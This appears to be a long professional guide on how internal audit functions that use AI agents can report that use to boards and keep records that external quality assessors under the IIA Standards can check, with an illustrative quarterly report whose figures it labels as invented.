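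In Workiva's *One in Four Executives Say AI Errors Have Reached External Audiences* (2026), 26% of executives said that internal audits had detected AI errors that reached board members or people outside the company. Workiva polled 2,272 professionals in finance, risk and sustainability, including 847 C-level executives such as chief financial officers. If all 847 answered, the 26% is about 220 people. Hodge, who covered the survey for the trade publication Compliance Week, describes these as errors the organisation failed to catch before sharing the output.

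The figure has several limits:

- It combines boards with external audiences, so the share for boards alone could be much lower.
- It counts executives who know of an error. A company with a weak audit function may have just as many errors and report none.
- The errors came to light in audits of the company's use of AI, as FM magazine's *AI errors and poor data quality fuel investor scrutiny* makes clear. The survey therefore gives no error rate for the auditors' own agents.
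- Workiva sells software for traceable financial reporting, and benefits if executives worry about untraceable AI.

Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate* (2026) reports that 45% of the same executives were very confident and 39% somewhat confident in the accuracy of AI output in an annual report without human review. If they all answered both questions, at least 10% were confident despite knowing of errors that had escaped, since the 84% who were confident and the 26% who knew of such errors add up to 110%.

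In *AI in the Audit Room*, published in Compliance Week in October, Klokner (2026) writes that most organisations have an AI policy but far fewer test whether it works, and that internal audit often finds errors only after the output has reached the board, a regulator or the public. An audit function that uses agents should expect its board to ask who would catch the same kind of error in an audit report.

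### A one-page quarterly report

A chief audit executive could answer most of these questions on one page each quarter. All the figures in this example are invented.

| AI agents in internal audit | October to December 2026 | Previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Engagements in which agents did any work | 5 of 8 | 3 of 7 |
| Conclusions that depend on agent testing | 2 (supplier payments, user access) | 1 (travel expenses) |
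| Tests run by agents | 24 of 60 (40%) | 11 of 52 (21%) |
| Items on which agents decided | 6,400 (160 reported, 6,240 cleared) | 2,900 (90 reported, 2,810 cleared) |
| Items reviewed by auditors | All 160 reported, and 300 cleared items chosen at random | All 90 reported, and 300 cleared items chosen at random |
| Errors found in the sample of cleared items | 3 | 5 |
| Agent decisions that auditors overrode | 12 of 460 (2.6%) | 24 of 390 (6.2%) |
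| Planted errors that reviewers caught | 14 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Reviewed items that auditors could not trace to evidence | 5 (4 retested, 1 unresolved) | 2 (both retested) |
| Changes of model or vendor | 1 (new model in the payments agent on 9 November, tested on 150 past payments) | None |
| Effect on conclusions | The supplier payments conclusion excludes one payment of 38,000 euros, the unresolved item | None |

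A director with two minutes should read the second and last rows. The second lists the conclusions that would be unsupported without the agents' work, and the last gives the consequences of anything that went wrong. The figures in between help a director decide what to ask.

### How the figures can mislead

Agents' share of the work in the same quarter can look small or large, depending on what the auditor counts. Agents ran 40% of the tests, but those were the large ones. If auditors examined another 600 items by hand, agents decided on 6,400 of 7,000 items, or 91%. Only two of the eight conclusions, or 25%, depended on agents. Counting the engagements that used agents is even cruder, because an agent that looked up a few policies counts the same as one that cleared thousands of payments.

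With a long list, the number of items sampled matters far more than the percentage, so a sample of 300 cleared items out of 6,240 is stronger than its share of less than 5% suggests. The chief audit executive could make the coverage look better by combining the two groups and reporting that auditors reviewed 460 of 6,400 decisions, or 7%. But the extra 160 are all reported items, and reviewing those cannot reveal a missed problem.

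Reporting only "three errors" could also mislead readers, because the reviewers found them in a sample of 300 of the 6,240 cleared items. That 1% error rate implies about 62 wrong decisions in total. The reviewers caught only 14 of the 20 errors that a colleague had planted, so the true number is probably closer to 90, though chance could put it well above or below that. The error rate may also be higher for some tests. If all three errors came from the user access test, and that test supplied 60 of the sampled items, its error rate was 5%.

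The override rate is the hardest figure to interpret. If reviewers never overturn a correct decision, it depends on two things:

$$\text{override rate} = \text{agent's error rate} \times \text{share of errors that reviewers notice}$$

An override rate of 2% can mean that the agent gets 2% of decisions wrong and the reviewer notices every error, or that it gets 10% wrong and the reviewer notices a fifth of the errors. The planted errors help to distinguish these cases. In the example, the override rate fell from 6.2% to 2.6%, which suggests a better agent, but the reviewers also caught three fewer planted errors. With only 20 planted errors, that drop could easily be due to chance. A director could also ask how long reviewers spent on each item, because a fall in the typical time from four minutes to forty seconds would make the improvement doubtful.

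A high override rate is also ambiguous, because the agent may be poor, the rule may be vague, or the auditors may distrust good results. Splitting the overrides by direction helps. Of the 12 in the example, nine were items that the agent reported and an auditor cleared, which wasted some time. The other three were problems that the agent had cleared, and they matter more to the board.

A low number of untraceable items may mean that nobody looked hard. The auditors tried to trace only 460 items, and if they drew that sample from the agent log, they could not have picked an item missing from the log. A report sent in January would then have omitted the 20 supplier payments whose decisions the supervisor found missing in February. Drawing the sample from the payment system's list avoids this problem. If someone finds a gap after a report has been sent, the next quarterly report should correct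 the earlier figure.

"None" under changes of model or vendor could mean only that the vendor didn't announce a change. The chief audit executive can check the logs to see which model responded. The row also omits changes the agent's owner made to its instructions, which can affect decisions as much as a new model does.

These weaknesses get worse when a figure becomes a target. If the board approved a target of agents running 60% of tests, auditors would have a reason to give agents work that doesn't suit them. If the target were an override rate below 3%, reviewers could meet it by reading less carefully. A target of catching at least 16 of 20 planted errors is safer, provided someone outside the engagement plants the errors and makes them reasonably hard to catch.

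### Disclosing every use, or only those that affect conclusions

The quarterly page lists only the conclusions that depend on agents. Some directors would want to know about every use of AI, and guidance from regulators and advisers on AI elsewhere in the company partly supports them. CPAB (2026), Canada's regulator of public company auditors, says that effective oversight requires management to explain clearly how the organisation uses AI, including in controls and estimates. PwC's *Your Q3 audit committee guide* (2026) advises audit committees to understand where finance processes use AI. It would be odd for a committee to ask the finance director about this but not the chief audit executive.

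The best argument for disclosing every use of AI is that auditors cannot reliably tell in advance which uses will matter. Deloitte Australia treated the AI's work on citations as a publishing task, and the false references damaged the entire report. A mistake in planning can also do wider damage. Suppose an agent summarises forty supplier contracts and leaves out a clause that lets one supplier raise its prices without approval. The auditors then leave price increases out of the scope. Their tests and conclusions may all be sound, but the board will not hear about the risk. If the rule covered only AI used to reach conclusions, the auditors would not have to disclose that an agent wrote the summary.

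A rule to disclose every use of an agent is also easier to enforce than a rule to disclose only significant uses. An auditor who must decide which uses were significant has some incentive to decide that an embarrassing one was insignificant. When every use must be disclosed, a supervisor only has to compare the disclosure with the list of runs.

The case against disclosing every use of AI is that directors would learn to skip the notice. With 93% of Gartner's respondents reporting some use of AI, a notice that it helped with the audit would soon appear on nearly every report. Directors would then be likely to miss it on the one report where an agent cleared most of the transactions. Audit committees also have little time, and auditors have never listed every spreadsheet formula they used. Similarly, under the FRC's approach to external audit files, a tool that only writes first drafts may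 need no record.

Full disclosure could also lead directors to doubt sound work. Workiva found that 89% of the 367 institutional investors it polled were concerned about the accuracy of AI in corporate disclosures. If directors share that concern, they may discount a report because AI corrected its grammar. Auditors who expect that reaction may quietly go back to using unapproved tools, and the audit function would then lose both the record and the disclosure of their AI use.

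The two sides disagree mainly about whether auditors can identify the important uses. In testing they usually can, by asking whether the conclusion would have enough support without the agent's work. In planning this is much harder, because the harm comes from something nobody tested. The most workable rule is probably for the audit function to keep a complete list of uses, available to any director who asks, and to report to the board only those that a conclusion depends on or that led the auditors to leave something out of scope. The contract summary would be reported for the second reason. The rule would miss a risk that the agent never mentioned and the auditors never considered, but a notice that AI had helped with planning would not reveal that risk either.

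### When AI summarises the report for directors

Even a carefully worded report may reach a director only as an AI-written summary. Directors have begun to use AI, according to Deloitte's *How boards are using AI today*, and vendors are building it into the software that distributes board papers. BriefGlance's *Diligent Automates Internal Audit with AI, Aims to Bridge Boardroom Visibility Gap* (2026), for example, describes how Diligent's Smart Prep 360 looks for anomalies in board materials and its AuditAI turns them into tasks for the auditors.

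AI can work at every stage of the loop between auditors and directors. One agent tests the payments, another drafts the report, a third program shows the directors what seems unusual, and what it flags becomes the first agent's next assignment. If the third program misreads a table, the auditors may spend a week on a problem that doesn't exist. More seriously, directors may give less attention to anything it doesn't flag. The auditors should record which board paper and passage led to each new task, so that they can check the passage before starting work.

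Summaries tend to lose qualifications. Suppose the auditors could support their conclusion for only 107 of 127 payments, and wrote, "Controls were satisfactory for the 107 payments we could verify." If a summary shortens this to "Payment controls were satisfactory," a busy reader may not notice the difference, but the summary now gives assurance about 20 payments that the auditors deliberately excluded. Junko Swain, Workiva's chief accounting officer, told Accounting Today that AI output often looks polished even when the data behind it is flawed, and that generic tools cannot trace numbers back to their source. Her company sells an alternative, but a director can easily test the second claim by asking the tool where a figure came from and opening the page it cites.

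To check a summary, a director needs:

- the original report, in the version that the chief audit executive approved
- a link from each statement in the summary to the passage that supports it
- a numbered list of all the findings with their ratings, so that a missing one is noticeable
- the scope limitations and exclusions in the auditors' own words

A director can use the links to check what the summary includes and the numbered list to see what it leaves out. If the report has fourteen findings and the summary covers five, the director can look through the other nine in a minute or two and decide whether any should have been included.

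Directors will have less need for AI summaries of audit reports if the chief audit executive writes a short summary of each report, approves it along with the report and asks the board secretary to put it first in the papers. A director who still prefers an AI summary can then compare the two. If they differ on a conclusion or an exclusion, the director should check the full report and, if that doesn't resolve the difference, ask the chief audit executive. Directors should use only tools the organisation has approved, because pasting an audit report into a personal chatbot account could expose control weaknesses that the company has not yet fixed.

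## Showing the record to an external quality assessor

Standard 8.4 requires an external quality assessment of the audit function at least every five years, so directors don't have to rely only on the chief audit executive's account of it. The chief audit executive must plan the assessment and discuss the plan with the board. A qualified, independent assessor or team must carry it out, and at least one person involved must hold an active Certified Internal Auditor designation from the IIA.

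According to the IIA's *When should our internal audit activity have an external QA?* (2024), the five-year period for a first external assessment begins when a function formally adopts the Standards. An assessor can find that date in audit committee minutes or changes to the function's charter. A function that adopted the Standards in January 2025 needs its first assessment by January 2030 and may have used agents for several years by then.

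The IIA does not regard colleagues from another department, or staff of a parent company, as independent assessors. Two organisations can't assess each other either, though three or more similar organisations may be able to take turns.

A function can also assess itself and have an independent outsider validate the result. The function typically documents a full assessment against the Standards, and the validator determines whether it was complete and accurate. The validator therefore starts from the function's own account. If the self-assessors looked only at what the agents reported, the validator may also overlook the items the agents cleared, unless he or she independently selects some of the agents' decisions to check.

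The board should approve the assessor's competencies and independence, and require the complete results directly from the assessor. That way, if three engagements have no usable log, the directors will learn this from the assessor rather than from a summary by the person responsible for the logs. The board should also approve the plan and timeline for fixing the problem.

### What the function's own assessments contribute

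Standard 12.1 requires two kinds of internal assessment. Ongoing monitoring consists mainly of supervisors' reviews of planning, workpapers and reports. In a periodic self-assessment, someone checks the function against every standard. Someone from elsewhere in the organisation who knows enough about internal auditing can do this, which helps a two-person function where the agent's owner would otherwise assess the agent. The chief audit executive must document both kinds of assessment, and the external assessor must include them in the evaluation.

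A self-assessor can examine an agent's work while the log still exists. Suppose an agent tests supplier payments in February 2026. In June, a colleague who had no part in the test picks five payments the agent reported and twenty it cleared, traces each one, redoes the decision and writes down the result. An external assessor can read that dated record in 2030, even if the vendor deleted the log years earlier. The record doesn't replace the assessor's own check, but it is much better than an auditor's memory of a test done four years earlier.

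The IIA's *Internal Audit Quality 2024 and Beyond* (2024) adds that the function must keep the documentation of its quality programme. For agents, that could include the results of planted errors, comparisons with source-system records, and tests of new model versions. This documentation often covers several engagements, so people are unlikely to look for it in a single engagement file.

### How an assessor works through agent engagements

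The IIA's *Quality Assessment Manual, 2024 Edition* (2024) gives assessors an initial data request, fieldwork templates and a model for reaching a rating. National institutes can add their own rules. Since January 2025, Dutch assessors have had to use IIA Netherlands' *Scaling Guidelines, based on GIAS* (2024), which sets out how many shortcomings lead to which rating. The guidelines don't bind assessors elsewhere, and the institute planned to improve them after the first year's assessments, so the thresholds may have changed. The guidelines still illustrate how a gap in an agent's record could affect the outcome.

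The assessor first reads the methodology. If agents do any testing, it should explain which tests they may run, who approves them, what they log and how long the function keeps the log. The dates matter as much as the text, because if an agent ran its first live test in February and the rules for agents date from September, the function used agents without rules for seven months. The list of agents and the training records help show that auditors follow the methodology.

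The assessor should also look for a procedure for correcting reports. IIA Netherlands treats the lack of one as nonconformance with Standard 11.4, even if the audit function has never issued a report with a significant error. An audit function that has not yet had trouble with an agent still has to decide what it would do if it discovered missing decisions after issuing a report.

Next, the assessor selects engagements. The Dutch thresholds assume a representative selection of four files, which can easily miss the agents. Suppose that 15 engagements took place over six months, and three of them reached conclusions that depended on an agent's testing. If the assessor picks four at random, the chance that none of the three is among them is:

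$$\frac{12}{15} \times \frac{11}{14} \times \frac{10}{13} \times \frac{9}{12} \approx 0.36$$

If all three files share the same flaw, the selection will include at most one of them about 85% of the time. Under the Dutch thresholds, a shortcoming in one file out of four is still compatible with general conformance. However, the assessor must examine whether a serious shortcoming is a one-off or structural. An agent's shortcoming is more likely to be structural, because an agent whose recorder lacks a field for reasons will omit them in every engagement, while an auditor who forgets to explain a decision may remember next time.

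The chief audit executive can help by giving the assessor the full list of agent uses before the assessor selects engagements to review. The assessor can then include at least one engagement that depended on an agent and choose individual decisions from it at random.

### Inspecting the workpapers

For an agent's test, the assessor needs evidence of several things, only some of which the Standards require:

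| What the assessor looks for | Force | Evidence from a payments test |
|---|---|---|
| A competent person could repeat the work and get the same results (Standard 14.6) | Must | The rule, the full list of payments, the decision on each and the documents behind it |
| An internal auditor assigned to each task, and the tools used (13.6) | Must | The auditor's name, with the agent's name and version entered separately |
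| Supervision (12.3) | Must | Dated review notes and a list of the decisions the supervisor redid |
| Population, sample size and sampling method (13.6) | Should | The full list and the random seed for the reviewer's sample of cleared payments |
| Software used in the analysis (14.2) | Example of evidence | Names and versions of the agent's tools |
| Prompts and the checks on AI output (prompting advice of August 2026) | Advice | The saved instructions and the results of the checks |
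| Every tool call | Not mentioned | The complete agent log |

A function could in principle conform without the last item. If the agent only compared two columns in a spreadsheet, the assessor can repeat the work using the spreadsheet and the rule. But if the agent searched three systems and accepted an email in place of a signature, the assessor will probably need the log to find out which evidence it used.

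The assessor can carry out a useful check without understanding how the model works. For payment 84, the assessor can trace the decision back to the budget holder's email and judge whether the payment should have passed. If the assessor needs an hour of the auditors' help to do this, the file is probably not good enough.

IIA Netherlands gives assessors the principle "If it's not documented, it's not done" for engagement files. A supervisor may have redone fifty of the agent's decisions, but if the file contains only a signature, the assessor has no reason to credit that work. The institute also treats failure to validate that information is accurate and complete as nonconformance with Standard 4.3, on professional scepticism. The file should therefore include the comparison between the agent's extract and the ledger, with the date and the name of the auditor who made it.

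### Interviewing the people involved

Interviews help the assessor find out whether people worked in the way the file describes. The most revealing questions are specific:

- The auditor who ran the test can explain what counted as a valid approval and describe a payment on which he or she disagreed with the agent.
- The supervisor can describe how the sample of cleared payments was chosen and what happened to the last disputed decision.
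- The agent's owner can open the record of the latest model change and the test that followed it.
- A director can say whether the board knew that an agent had done most of the testing.

If the auditor can't explain the rule, they probably didn't review much before signing the workpaper. People forget details from years ago, so an assessor should be more lenient about those and rely on the file. Even a good explanation can't make up for missing documentation, because Standard 14.6 requires it.

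### How a gap affects the rating

In the Dutch system, which uses the IIA manual's four-point scale, the assessor rates each requirement and combines the results into ratings for the standard, the principle and finally the whole function:

- Full conformance means that everything is in order.
- General conformance means that there are gaps, but the function achieves the intent of the standard.
- Partial conformance means that the function doesn't achieve the intent, but could correct the problem with relatively little work.
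- Nonconformance means that it doesn't achieve the intent and needs relatively significant corrections.

For principles and the overall result, assessors use the same four levels but call them "achievement". According to the *Factsheet Quality Pre Assessment 2026*, an overall rating of full achievement requires full conformance with all 52 standards, so one poorly documented agent test could keep an audit function from getting the top rating.

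The consequences further down the scale are less obvious. IIA Netherlands marks some requirements as critical, so that a low rating on one of them determines the rating of the whole standard. In Standard 14.6, the critical requirements are the ability to repeat the work and the retention of the documentation. The Dutch rules would lead to these results if everything else were in order:

| Problem | Standard | Principle | Best overall result under the table |
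|---|---|---|---|
| Three of four files, and further files the assessor checks, lack the reasons for cleared items | 14.6: nonconformance | 14: not achieved | General achievement |
| The function updated its methodology for agents only in part | 9.3: partial conformance | 9: partial achievement | General achievement |
| The function has no documented retention period, and the assessor treats this as nonconformance | 5.2: nonconformance | 5: not achieved | Nonachievement |

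A missing retention period could lower the overall result more than a widespread failure to document agents' decisions, because the Dutch table gives more weight to ethics, governance and management than to individual engagements. In practice, the documentation failure would probably also lower the rating for supervision, since somebody approved the engagement files, and an assessor might rate unclear retention rules as partial conformance. The table also lets assessors depart from its result if they explain why.

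Assessors elsewhere have similar discretion. The IIA (2024) describes the overall rating as a conclusion, so a shortfall on one standard doesn't automatically lower it. CLA's *The Global Internal Audit Standards* also emphasises the assessor's judgment about whether a function with limited resources has shown enough intent to conform. A two-person function might get some credit for keeping a simple but complete list of decisions instead of buying an expensive logging system. However, an assessor still can't repeat a test if its evidence no longer exists.

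Repairs also take time, and under the Dutch rules, a standard that the function doesn't yet fully meet can be rated at most partial conformance while corrective work is in progress. A chief audit executive who discovers a faulty recorder a month before the assessment can disclose the fault and start fixing it, but shouldn't expect a higher rating for the affected standard.

### Looking for a rule on agent logs

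The Standards on quality, supervision, work programs and documentation contain no specific rule about agent logs. The IIA's Topical Requirements don't provide one either, because they set a baseline for what auditors examine in certain risk areas, such as cybersecurity. They are mandatory when auditors give assurance on those subjects.

In March 2026, Kat Seeuws, the IIA's vice president for standards and guidance, listed the titles of forthcoming guidance in *IPPF Update* (Seeuws, 2026). The list included guides on data analytics, privacy and small audit functions, but no title about auditors' own use of agents. The data analytics guides came out in May. According to the IIA's catalogue, *The IPPF*, the guide on analytics skills also covers AI, though as a matter of competence.

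The closest guidance is the IIA's prompting advice of August 2026, which recommends keeping prompts and documenting how auditors validated the output, but doesn't mention tool calls or set a retention period. IIA Australia's white paper on methodology covers evidence and documentation standards for AI-assisted work, but it is a practitioner's view, not a requirement.

Assessors therefore have to apply the general requirement that a competent person could repeat the work. One assessor may accept a list of decisions and the supporting documents, while another may ask for every tool call. While planning the assessment, the chief audit executive can show the assessor the record of one finished agent engagement and ask what is missing. Asking early leaves time to export any log that is about to expire.

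### An engagement from 2026 in an assessment in 2030

Suppose an agent tests supplier payments on 16 February 2026, and the assessor arrives in January 2030. The vendor has withdrawn the model, the auditor who ran the test has left, and the payment system contains new supplier records. The assessor can't rerun the agent, but can still repeat the test if the file contains the evidence and the rule.

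The periods for which different records survive vary widely:

| Record or period | Length | Consequence for the February test |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's audit log export | 180 days | The export stops covering the run in mid-August 2026 |
| Files that Dutch assessors normally examine | Up to about 18 months back | An assessor in January 2030 starts with files from about July 2028 |
| Time between external assessments | Up to 5 years | The February file could be almost four years old |
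| Engagement file | Set by law and the organisation's policy | Depends on the policy |

IIA Netherlands wants an assessment to describe the current situation, so a Dutch assessor in 2030 would probably not open a file from early 2026. But if the function relies on an export that goes back 180 days, the assessor will still find no vendor logs for about two-thirds of the 18-month period. Assessors in other countries may go back further, and so may a court or an investigator looking into a fraud.

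Laws can also set minimum retention periods. An organisation in the EU should ask its lawyers whether the AI Act's log-keeping rules for high-risk systems apply to any of its agents, and from when. The answer may differ between an agent that tests payments and one that evaluates individual employees. Legal minimums are not designed around audit assessments, so a function that kept its logs for, say, six months could comply with such a law and still have no logs from February 2026 to show an assessor in 2030.

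Standard 14.6 doesn't set a number of years for keeping engagement records, but a function can work one out from the assessment cycle. An engagement that closes just after one assessment will be nearly five years old at the next, and the assessment and the board's response may take several more months. Keeping records for six years would therefore make them available until an assessor has had a chance to see them.

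Keeping full logs for six years has drawbacks, mainly the risk to confidentiality. As a compromise, the function could keep the full log for two years, which covers the Dutch reference period, and the decisions, rules and supporting documents for six. An assessor could still repeat the payments test in 2030, but could no longer examine the searches that produced nothing useful. The function should keep the full log longer for any engagement under dispute or investigation, and privacy law may require it to delete some personal data sooner.

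### What to copy when the engagement closes

When the engagement closes, an auditor should copy into the file anything that another party could delete or change:

- the complete log, including the content of messages and documents as well as their identifiers
- the agent's instructions and settings, and the version of the model that actually responded
- the full list of items, with the decision, rule and evidence for each
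- documents and reference lists that the source system may overwrite, such as the budget holders at the time of the test
- the auditors' corrections, the supervisor's review and the test results for that version of the agent
- the last hash, with the location of the separate copy that confirms it

The copy must also stay readable. If the log is in the vendor's own format, the function may not be able to open it after the contract ends, so plain text or another common format is safer. Encrypted entries can't be read without their keys, which someone must store separately and hand over when the agent's owner leaves. A one-page explanation of the field names also helps, because a reader in 2030 may not know what "status 4" means.

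A colleague can test the copy in half an hour by opening it on a computer without the vendor's software and tracing one reported and one cleared payment. The best time to do this is before closing the engagement, while the original log is still available.

### Whether assessors can judge the evidence

The Standards don't require an assessor to know anything about AI. The IIA's suggested qualifications cover knowledge of the Standards, experience as a chief audit executive, familiarity with the industry, previous assessments and training in how to conduct them. An assessment team could therefore have every suggested qualification without any of its members having read an agent log.

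One could argue that the requirement for a "qualified" assessor already covers AI expertise, because someone who can't assess the evidence for most of a function's testing is hardly qualified to assess that function. The IIA applies similar reasoning to government bodies, saying that the team should know about public sector activities and governance. But it doesn't say the same about technology, and a chief audit executive who hired a team without AI expertise could reasonably say that the team met the written requirement.

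Much of the work doesn't need a specialist, since any experienced auditor can check whether a decision follows from a rule and an invoice. It is harder to judge what the log might have missed, such as whether the agent could reach a system without passing through the recorder, or whether an administrator could replace both the log and its hashes. An assessor without technical knowledge may assume that a long, tidy log is complete.

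The board can deal with this when it approves the team's competencies. It could ask for one member who has examined software logs before, or for a specialist who spends a day or two on the agents. A small function that finds even that expensive could instead ask the organisation's IT security staff to demonstrate the recorder's coverage to the assessor, who would have to remember that those staff are not independent of the organisation.

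Some assessments may encourage functions to adopt AI without a close check of the records. In *Why Maturity Assessments Add Value to External Quality Assessments*, Kahl and Woller (2025) describe a five-level maturity scale that the IIA's own assessment service uses alongside the conformance ratings. At the highest level, a function is an early adopter of emerging technology. Kahl and Woller urge functions to embrace AI in planning, testing and management, but they describe no test of the records that AI leaves behind. The highest level also requires full achievement of every principle, so poor documentation should rule out that rating if the assessor notices it.

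### When adopting agents justifies an earlier assessment

A board and chief audit executive can choose to have an assessment before the five years are up. The IIA gives several possible reasons, including "significant changes in internal audit methodologies", but doesn't say whether using AI agents counts as one. An early assessment is voluntary unless a law or regulator requires it.

The answer should depend on what the agents do. The methodology has barely changed if they only find documents and tidy drafts, but if they decide which payments pass, they have taken over judgments that auditors used to make, and the function has probably had to rewrite its rules on evidence and review. If the chief audit executive updated the methodology because Standard 9.3 requires a response to significant changes, they would have trouble arguing that this change was insignificant.

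The function has good reasons not to rush an external assessment. An assessment costs money and takes auditors' time, and in the first few months there may be only one or two finished agent engagements to examine. An early assessor might also spend much of the time on problems the auditors already know about. IIA Netherlands considers it pointless to review practices from before a significant change, which suggests waiting until the function has enough files from after the change.

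A good time to show the record to an external assessor is probably about a year after agents begin making decisions on test items. By then there should be several files to review, and the auditors can still correct a bad habit before it affects five years of work. If the next assessment is due within another year, bringing it forward gains little.

The IIA manual covers gap assessments as well as full external ones, and an internal audit function could also hire someone to compare only two or three agent engagements with the relevant standards. This would not replace the assessment that Standard 8.4 requires, but the board would learn much sooner and at a lower cost whether an outsider can follow the records.

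### Other outside readers

External auditors may want to use some of the internal auditors' work when they examine the annual accounts. They follow their own professional rules in deciding how far to rely on it. For a payments test, the internal auditors should tell them which decisions an agent made, which of those a person redid, and what went wrong.

External auditors who recheck the test with a similar agent may repeat the original agent's mistakes, so they would do better to check a sample by hand or with a plain script. The firm that audits the company's accounts may also be a poor choice as its quality assessor, because the IIA lists such audits among the relationships that could impair an assessor's independence.

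Bank supervisors and other regulators can ask for more than the Standards require. The IIA notes that organisations in highly regulated industries may have to undergo more frequent or broader assessments. A bank's audit function should therefore ask its supervisor which records to keep before choosing a vendor or a retention period. It should also decide in advance who may release a log, because one file could contain the details of thousands of customers and the auditors' tentative suspicions about employees.

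In the public sector, the assessors may be auditors from other public bodies. Internal audit functions in the same tier of government can't assess each other if they report to the same chief audit executive. Three separate functions could take turns assessing one another, but if all three use the same government-wide agent, each has a reason to hope that the others find nothing wrong with it. An assessor from outside the group, or at least a technical specialist, would be a better judge of the shared agent.

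Public bodies may also have to disclose documents under freedom of information laws. The IIA says that audit methodologies in the public sector should include the rules on which documents an organisation must release or withhold. An agent log can contain both public and confidential information on the same page, such as a payment rule next to an employee's bank details. Storing decisions and rules separately from the documents behind them would make it easier to release one without the other.
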